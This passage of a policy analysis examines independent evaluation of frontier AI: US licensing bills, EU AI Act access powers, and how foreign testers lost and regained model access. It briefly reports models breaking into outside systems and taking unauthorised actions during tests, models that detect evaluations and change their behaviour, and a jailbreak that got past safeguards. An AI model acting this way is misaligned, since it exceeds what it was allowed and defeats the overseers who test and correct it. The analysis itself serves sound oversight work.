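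The IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. It would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the fixes were adequate. If new capabilities undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplementary report. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time.

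The IVO could refer violations to the US attorney general and to any state attorney general who had opted into the scheme. They, not the IVO, could sue for penalties and an injunction. A federal suit would pause any state suit over the same violations. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development or use. The bill would largely shield a licensed IVO from lawsuits if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe.

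Developers can now talk to METR knowing that it has no enforcement role, which is the main attraction of an unlicensed evaluator. METR would lose this advantage if it became a licensed evaluator (an IVO), because its conclusions would reach the Commerce Department automatically and engineers might be more guarded with its staff. In return, it could insist on seeing what developers would rather not show. The bill also lets an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, but they take on the same duties, so subcontracting would not restore the advantage.

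All of this would take time. If the July bill had become law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would have been due by the end of June. If the first IVO with room for a client had received its licence that day, existing developers would have had until mid-2028 to hire one.

### From the June draft to the November revision

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released the draft in June. It would have made CAISI the main licensing body and had it set the acceptable level of risk, working with the White House science office, the national security agencies and outside experts. An attorney general could have asked a court to block a model that an IVO found too dangerous.

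The July bill moved licensing to the new under secretary and gave the commerce secretary the power to issue emergency orders. King thinks CAISI should supply methods that everyone can use and need not regulate anyone. Moving licensing would also spare CAISI from having to license private evaluators while asking developers to share their models voluntarily.

Both versions would have overridden some state laws. The June draft would have displaced state rules on model development, and more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. The July bill would have displaced a narrower set of state rules, in areas such as auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

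Trahan published a summary of a further revision on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revision keeps the IVOs but no longer overrides stronger state laws. They call it the least prescriptive of the three serious federal bills on frontier AI because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, previously the Republican co-leader, is not formally on the new bill for now, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

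### The states and the White House move first

In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, qualified professionals will carry out the audits, which concern catastrophic risk. The law gives private evaluators clients who must hire somebody, which voluntary access has never done, but it does not guarantee work for any particular evaluator. An audit also does not have to involve hands-on testing, since an auditor can learn a good deal about a company's risk assessments from documents and interviews.

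Under California's SB 813 of September 2026, a state agency will recognise independent verification organisations (IVOs) that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use them. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five IVOs. State recognition might help a little-known nonprofit get its first invitation from a developer, though the developer can still refuse access.

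The White House may create demand for external evaluators sooner than any of these laws. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. With only weeks left, companies are likely to turn to evaluators they already know.

### Would developers choose lenient verifiers?

Under the July bill, as in Illinois, the developer hires its own verifier. Because it must be assessed every six months, the developer has an incentive to choose a verifier that asks few questions, and verifiers have an incentive to ask few questions to win its business. Very few companies would qualify as very large developers, so losing a single client could ruin a verifier.

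King expects reputation and the threat of losing a licence to prevent this. His argument from reputation is the weaker one. He is surely right that no developer wants a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive, but a lenient verifier can be quick, competent and cheap. Reputation would work better if customers, insurers or investors cared which IVO a company used, and so far there is little sign that they do.

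The threat of losing its licence is a more serious deterrent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer then failed to make. An IVO would therefore have good reason to put its doubts in writing. But the deterrent depends on someone discovering the failure. Catastrophes are rare, and a careless verifier could keep its licence for years because nothing had yet gone wrong. The under secretary's power to order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings helps, because an IVO that expected a second team to repeat its work would be less inclined to be careless.

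The most direct remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, help fund them with industry fees, and assign them to audits. Auditors would then have no client to please. The proposal keeps auditors private partly because, in Garcia and Siegel Singh's view, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. The same concern applies to the clearinghouse, which could assign friendly auditors to favoured companies if it came under political direction. A published rota or random assignment among qualified auditors would reduce that risk.

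*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which leave developers room to choose but are meant to make a weak audit easy to recognise. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2 the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the whole company. At level 4 the auditor could rule out material deception by the developer. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

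With such a scale, a company could not present a week of queries as a full investigation. Customers or legislators could also demand a particular level, which is more precise than demanding "an independent audit". But the level describes only how much the auditor examined, and a lenient auditor can examine a great deal and still judge it too generously. The paper therefore adds standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies.

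The two remedies would work better together. A clearinghouse could assign an evaluator and specify the assurance level, leaving the developer to negotiate only over security. But the Federation of American Scientists proposes to fund its scheme through opt-in fees from companies. Unless the law required developers to take part, those that most wanted a lenient verifier could stay out of the scheme and hire one.

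## Legal powers to demand access

Unlike CAISI, UK AISI and METR, the EU AI Office can legally require developers to hand over a model for testing. The office is part of the European Commission, which holds the powers. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request information, then access to the model, and then changes to the model or its removal from the market. It can fine a developer that refuses. By early December 2026, its only known use of these powers was to request information.

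### Requests for information

The act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the AI Office held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it pressed developers to improve how they assess and reduce risks. It still prefers these talks and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough.

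Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from a developer. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, under the heading "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations.

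The questions about evaluators could matter well beyond Brussels. Evaluators rarely publicise a developer's refusal, but the Commission can now ask the developer directly.

A developer that ignores a simple request doesn't immediately face a penalty. The Commission can then send a second request, and the developer risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

### Demands for the model itself

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. One is to check whether a developer is complying with the act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The other is to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. The second ground doesn't require information requests to have failed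 first, so it would be the quicker route to a model that looked dangerous. On either ground, the Commission must give its reasons, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through APIs, which let software send queries to a model, and through other technical means "including source code". Source code shows how a company trains and runs a model, but not what the model has learned, which is stored in its weights.

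The European Commission settled most of the doubt about the depth of its access in July 2026, when it adopted the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The rules list the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify its state while it runs, which amounts to white-box access. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators similar access, but the Commission can set a deadline and fine a company that misses it.

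The rules also bar a developer from imposing technical limits that "materially impede" the evaluation, such as a tight cap on queries. The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, because the developer could otherwise read the test questions and train its next model to do well on them.

Outside experts can carry out an evaluation on the Commission's behalf. The Commission finds them through an open call or a standing list, or appoints members of the scientific panel directly. To judge their independence, it looks at shared ownership, staff and resources, and at contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo would have to explain the agreements with developers that gave them their experience, although such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto.

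Such an appointment could let a nonprofit or for-profit company test a model after the developer had refused it access. The right of access would still belong to the Commission, but the evaluator could benefit from it without changing its own legal form.

The Commission may need the help. Before the powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), and UK AISI has more than twice that many technical staff. Access alone will not settle every question. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and argues that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve this. Apollo considers white-box access necessary for testing such models, which could be true even if that access is not sufficient.

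### Measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. It can also require the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.

Fines under the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day would take about four years to reach that amount. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access to a model as well as for breaking the EU act's other rules. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a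 reply.

In an emergency, the July rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. This comes close to a veto on release, but the Commission must also find that, at first sight, the developer has broken the act. It could not use this power to block a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

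### The first cases

The Commission's first test concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both developers voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a press report relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

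In a further request in November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and risk assessment (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

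More than three months after its first requests, the Commission was still collecting documents. Some of this delay comes from using the law for the first time, and later cases may go faster. But developers often give voluntary evaluators a model only days before release, and a procedure that takes months cannot produce findings in time for the release decision.

In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the Commission to go on to evaluations, market removal and fines. According to Uuk, they argue that the act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. This is a good reason to use Article 92, since further requests for information would mostly produce more of these declarations.

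### Models that have not reached the EU market

The AI Act mainly regulates models that a company has placed on the EU market, meaning first supplied there in the course of business. It exempts research, testing and development before that point. This leaves a gap in the period when evaluators would need pre-deployment access.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, lets its own engineers use it until June, releases it in the United States in July and brings it to Europe in September. Until June, the developer can say that it is doing exempt research, and in July and August that it has not yet placed the model on the EU market. The Commission can clearly demand access only from September. Staying out of Europe for good would cost a large developer a great deal, but a delay of a few weeks would cost much less.

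The Commission would still know that the model existed, because developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The compliance dialogues can also cover developers' plans for testing the model. But the Commission lacks a clear right to run its own tests at that stage.

The July rules suggest that the Commission believes it can act just before a release, because an order keeping a model off the market makes most sense before the model is released. But the rules are an implementing regulation, which can fill in the details of the act but not extend it. If a developer challenged a pre-release order, the court would have to decide whether the act itself allows it.

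Both of the summer's incidents happened during testing, so they raise the same problem. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts had questioned that reading in October. The Commission's case would be stronger if an escaped model was a version of one already on sale in Europe, since the developer would then have had continuing duties towards that model.

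In the months before August, the Commission was pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. A spokesperson said the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" that access once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. There has been no public sign since then of a formal demand for any model.

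### American and British proposals

Legislation can make an evaluator harder to abolish and can force developers to cooperate with it. The main American and British proposals, none of which is law, differ in which of these they would do.

| Proposal | Permanence for the evaluator | Compulsion for developers |
|---|---|---|
| House bill on CAISI | Yes | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No, the programme ends after seven years unless renewed | Yes, testing before release |
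| MONITOR Act | Yes | Yes, approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes | Yes, government evaluators inside companies |
| British promise of 2024 | Yes | Yes, by making voluntary agreements binding |

The House bill would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, its sponsor, called the proposed $20 million a year insufficient. He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Roll Call reports that he withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. The bill would only authorise the $20 million, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. A Senate bill, S 3952, would likewise make the centre permanent and have it develop voluntary testing standards.

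A permanent centre would still be useful even if it could not compel developers to give it access. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that serious regulation of AI may become necessary within a few years, and that a government cannot build the expertise for it in days or even months. A centre established by Congress could recruit and plan with more confidence than one that a commerce secretary could close. But the bill would do little about CAISI's more immediate problems, since the government could still replace the centre's director or order it to stop talking to the public.

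Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, took almost the opposite approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The programme would have to start within 90 days. It would cover any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and the energy secretary could change that threshold only with Congress's approval.

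Under this bill, developers would have to supply code, training data, weights and details of a model's architecture on request. They could not release a covered model, even as open weights, without complying. The minimum penalty would be $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would close the gap in the European law, because the developer would have to cooperate before release. But the bill sets its threshold by the size of the training run, not by what the model can do. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and Congress might be slow to respond.

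The energy secretary would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days. The programme, with its seven-year limit, would therefore be something of an experiment, whose results would help Congress decide what to make permanent.

Under two newer proposals, a regulator in the Commerce Department would be permanent and could compel access. Hashim and colleagues describe them alongside the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. When UK AISI runs out of time, the developer releases the model anyway. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to wait for approval, so it would have a strong reason to supply whatever the evaluators lacked.

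The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could follow a model during training and while only employees were using it. The proposal is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The November elections may have improved the prospects for compulsory testing. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the commerce committee, published a framework under which NIST would set safety standards and the government and third parties would test models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) noted that she could return as the committee's chair if Democrats won the Senate, and they did. She has not yet published a bill, and her staff have left the question of penalties open.

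In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, said the government would legislate within a year to make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. He said it would also turn UK AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. UK AISI is still a directorate of the ministry, and its agreements are still voluntary.

Making the published British memorandums binding would not help much, because they contain too little about testing for a court to enforce. Parliament would need to write the terms into the law itself. Arm's-length status alone would not have prevented the 17 days in September 2026 when UK AISI could not get new models.

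### Would developers share less with a body that can punish them?

The main argument against giving an evaluator legal powers to demand access is that developers will tell it less. An engineer who mentions an embarrassing test result to a research partner may get help with it, but if the partner can also fine the company, the company's lawyers will want to read the message first. A developer can comply with every formal demand and still leave out the informal explanations that help an evaluator run a difficult test properly.

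Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, argues in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) that the institute should have no regulatory mandate. It says developers voluntarily give UK AISI unreleased models because they benefit from its competence. Bitkom's members include almost all the large international technology companies, which would naturally prefer a tester without powers. But what some developers told the Centre for Future Generations about UK AISI supports Bitkom's account.

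The question is pressing because both agencies that DE-AISI draws on enforce rules. The federal cybersecurity office has powers over information security. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) announced on 29 July that it had become Germany's market surveillance authority for the AI Act.

The Federal Network Agency cannot fine companies under the act's rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission enforces those. But when the agency needs help with its own supervisory work, it can ask the Commission to use its powers. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, warns that the agency could base such a request on a worrying result that a company had voluntarily shown DE-AISI. It adds that uncertainty about DE-AISI's future mandate is also a deterrent, since a scientific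 partner might later become a regulator.

Their remedy is an information barrier. DE-AISI would share general findings about frontier models with the two agencies, but no confidential information about a particular developer that the agencies could use for regulation. It could say, for example, that the best models can now find a certain kind of flaw in industrial software, without saying whose model found it or which safeguard failed.

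The barrier would be hard to maintain while the two agencies supply the institute's capacity. Someone who learns about a faulty safeguard at the institute cannot forget it when supervising the same company, so the institute would need staff who did no enforcement work. A barrier could also keep a serious finding from the officials best placed to act on it. Wählisch says that deciding what happens when researchers uncover a serious risk is among the most consequential choices Germany has to make. An exception for imminent danger would help, provided developers knew its limits before they shared anything.

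Some evidence suggests that developers prefer evaluators without legal powers. UK AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview by June 2026, while the Commission struggled to get access to the model before its powers began. Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which does not enforce the AI Act. But UK AISI also had more experience and an established relationship with Anthropic, and OpenAI voluntarily gave the Commission access to a new model. CAISI is harder to reconcile with such a preference, because it belongs to the department that took two of Anthropic's models off the market and is not known to have lost any partners as a result.

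The best-known evidence for separating the two roles comes from aviation. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, set up a programme for reporting such mistakes. The FAA soon concluded that its role as enforcer would discourage people from using the programme.

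NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting reports in 1976. The FAA still pays for the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before they share a report, and FAA rules prohibit using reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually also avoid a fine or a suspended licence. NASA has received more than two million reports.

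Pralle and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, with DE-AISI in NASA's role. The NASA arrangement shows that people will volunteer damaging information to a body alongside the regulator if they trust the separation between the two. But NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a detailed account of a new model's abilities could easily identify its developer even if it doesn't name the company.

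The reporting system also collects accounts of things that have already happened, whereas an evaluator needs to use the product itself. In American aviation that kind of access is not voluntary, because a manufacturer must satisfy the FAA that a new type of airliner is safe before airlines can carry passengers in it. Even the pilots' reports depend partly on the regulator, since protection from a penalty matters only if there would otherwise be one. The aviation example therefore supports separating a confidential channel from enforcement, but not doing without enforcement.

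A voluntary partner can also withdraw when the results look bad, when a release is late or, as UK AISI found in September 2026, when another government asks it to. OpenAI and Anthropic shared documents with the AI Office without a formal demand, so the office's powers did not end voluntary cooperation. But the office found the documents inadequate, and Article 91 allowed it to demand more.

Developers may benefit from a clear law. Bullock points out that the export controls the American government used against Anthropic's Fable 5 were not designed for AI models, and that the company got no due process. A developer that gives the Commission access at least knows the grounds for the demand, the largest possible fine and its right to reply. CAISI's partners have no comparable assurance about what the rest of the Commerce Department might do.

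Germany's DE-AISI could promise not to pass on what developers show it, and developers could still be compelled to give access, because the European Commission already has the power to demand a model. A company that refused to show DE-AISI anything might later have to answer to the Commission, though this threat would be weak for a model that had not yet reached the EU market.

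## Access for evaluators outside the developer's country

UK AISI tested Anthropic's most powerful models in the spring and summer of 2026, did not test the next one in September, and regained its access in October. Its legal form stayed the same throughout the year, so it can't explain these changes. The American government's attitude to foreign testers explains much more.

### How UK AISI lost access and regained it

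On 1 September, Anthropic released one new model as both Fable 5.1, which went on general sale, and Mythos 5.1, which lets vetted users do cybersecurity and biology work that Fable 5.1 blocks. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" for the time being.

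About a week later, the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before the release, although comparable American organisations had received it. The newspaper called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), a UK Cabinet Office spokesperson did not deny the report, but said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

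UK AISI could still use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but a refusal from Fable 5.1 is weak evidence of what Mythos 5.1 can do. The institute was also used to much deeper access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

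On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that Politico's source for the reasons was an unnamed senior American official, who said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Stan adds that an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, and that Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Two days before Politico's report, the companies had launched three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the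 request to cover these as well.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that the institute would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also reported that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied behind the scenes, according to Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its pre-release access and said it had worked closely with the United States to do so. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Next Web's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded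 to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap for Mythos 5.1 was longer, at 40 days from the model's release to the reported reversal.

It is less clear who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. The senior official told Politico that reviewing models first had been American policy "with every new frontier model", which suggests that Anthropic was already following the White House's wishes on 1 September. But UK AISI tested Astra the same week, and OpenAI rates Astra's cybersecurity capability as "critical", so danger alone can't explain why Mythos 5.1 was withheld. American agencies may have finished reviewing Astra before UK AISI tested it. Anthropic also had its own reason to be careful. It had paused some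 external cyber evaluations in August after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during UK AISI's tests. That might explain extra caution towards all outside testers, but not why American and foreign testers were treated differently.

The White House asked only that American agencies test models first, but this can leave British testers with no access before release. The executive order of June 2026 allows the American agencies up to 30 days. If a developer finishes a model 30 days before launch and the agencies use all of that time, the British testers can't start until the day the model is released to the public.

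Commentators disagreed about how much the episode mattered. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the United States loses useful findings when it shuts the British out. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected similar episodes to follow, and called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". In his view, Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and a network of foreign institutes with early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Access returned within about a month of his prediction, but Narayan's caution suggests that the British government takes the risk seriously.

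### European access to the Mythos models

Foreign governments had unequal access to the earlier Mythos models. UK AISI had Mythos Preview, the first of the family, in time to publish an evaluation in April 2026, while Germany's government at first had no access. The Next Web reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

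The European Union gained access to Claude Mythos 5 after five months of talks, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic offered it access in early June, but the American export-control order ended the offer within days, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to the model, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. The agency was studying a model that selected American organisations had been using since June, and its findings came too late to influence the release.

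There is no public sign that the EU AI Office has received any Mythos model, as opposed to documents about the summer's incidents. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, says that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, which ENISA is not. But Anthropic gave ENISA the model five weeks after the Commission's powers to demand one took effect, so the prospect of a formal demand may have helped. The two explanations are compatible, since a developer that expects a regulator to insist on access may prefer to deal with an EU body that is not a regulator.

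Britain's lead over the rest of Europe also had causes unrelated to legal form. UK AISI had a record of good work and a relationship with Anthropic dating from its founding. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That history did not help with Mythos 5.1. Neither a British directorate nor a European statutory agency got access to it.

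### What an export-control order does to a foreign evaluator

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as RUSI notes. It followed a warning from Amazon to the White House about a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, as CFR's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* explains. Two weeks later, the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

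American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if it happens in San Francisco. An order like Lutnick's therefore applies to foreigners wherever they are, whether they are British civil servants, employees of a German state-owned company or researchers at a French nonprofit. It can also affect American evaluators. METR could have kept testing under an order that exempted Americans, but only after taking any foreign staff off the work.

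Replacing an MOU with a binding contract would give little protection, because courts generally don't require a company to carry out a contract when doing so would be a crime. The European Commission can fine a developer for refusing access, but even its request would force the company to choose which government to obey. Breaking American export law can bring prison sentences as well as fines, so an American company would probably follow that law and argue with the Commission afterwards.

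The government that issues such an order can also make exceptions to it. Ticong points out that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could test Mythos 5 even though American restrictions otherwise limited the model to selected American organisations. The institute reports using Mythos 5 in 43 of 122 test runs. It did not get to test the model's successor, although no such order covered it.

The June order also applied to only one company. While Anthropic was barred from serving foreigners, OpenAI announced wider partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the EU. Its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on a test of reproducing known software flaws (85.6% to 83.8%), according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). A foreign evaluator's access that month depended on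 which developer the US government was in dispute with. Working with several developers gives an institute some protection against this, but the protection is limited, as the September request to both OpenAI and Anthropic shows.

### How foreign access could become more secure

Foreign governments have several ways to make access harder to withdraw. The evaluator's legal form matters more for some of them than for others.

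| Route | Who makes the commitment | Which evaluators can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty or agreement between governments | The governments | Any body that its government designates |
| Market-access law | The legislature of the country where the model is sold | Public authorities, and private bodies that the law empowers or an authority appoints |
| Testing on the developer's premises | The developer | Any body that can sign a contract, or whose parent can |
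| Joint testing | The participating institutes, with the developer's consent | Government-backed institutes of any form, with nonprofits as contractors |

Only states can conclude a treaty. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His core principle, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that humans must always retain control over AI systems. A country could accept that principle without giving foreign evaluators access to any model. A more direct route to access would be the "trusted partners" scheme that G7 governments discussed in June, which would open advanced AI to certain countries. Chatham House warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a gap between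 included and excluded countries.

Britain's access to American nuclear weapons research is a precedent for restoring access by agreement. In 1946 the US Congress cut Britain off from the research, despite wartime promises between the two countries' leaders. The exchange resumed under a formal agreement in 1958, after Congress changed the law. Britain's weapons laboratory at Aldermaston belonged to a statutory authority at the time. It moved into the defence ministry in 1973, private contractors began running it in 1993, and in 2021 the ministry took ownership of the company that operates it. The agreement stayed in force through all these changes because it bound the two governments rather than the laboratory.

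Britain waited 12 years for its 1958 nuclear agreement with the United States, and by then it had tested its own hydrogen bomb, so it had something to offer in return. In an agreement on AI testing, it could mainly offer UK AISI's expertise. The agreement would also need to cover export controls expressly, or a US commerce secretary could cut off access while the rest of it stayed in force.

Governments can regulate access to their own markets without the US government's consent. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 report by arguing that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The EU AI Office already has such powers, but they are weakest against a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer in Europe. The Commission could perhaps apply them indirectly through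 Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model with more restrictions. A British law would carry less leverage because the UK market is smaller than the EU's, but British authorities could inspect Google DeepMind's London headquarters and question staff there.

A state-owned company or a nonprofit can require developers to provide access to their models only if a legislature gives it that power. Germany already entrusts air traffic control to a federally owned limited company (GmbH), and it could in principle give a similar company the power to demand models for testing. A departmental unit like UK AISI would also need an act of Parliament, because ministers can't create such a power by reorganising their department.

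Testing on the developer's premises would address the security concerns that the White House gave as its reason in September, because the model and the test records would stay on the company's machines and the company could watch what the visitors did. It would not have helped in June, when the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Private evaluators have a modest advantage under such an order. A foreign company or nonprofit could set up an American subsidiary staffed by American citizens, whereas a UK AISI office in California would still be part of a foreign government. The subsidiary might have to keep technical details from its parent, which would then learn only the broad results.

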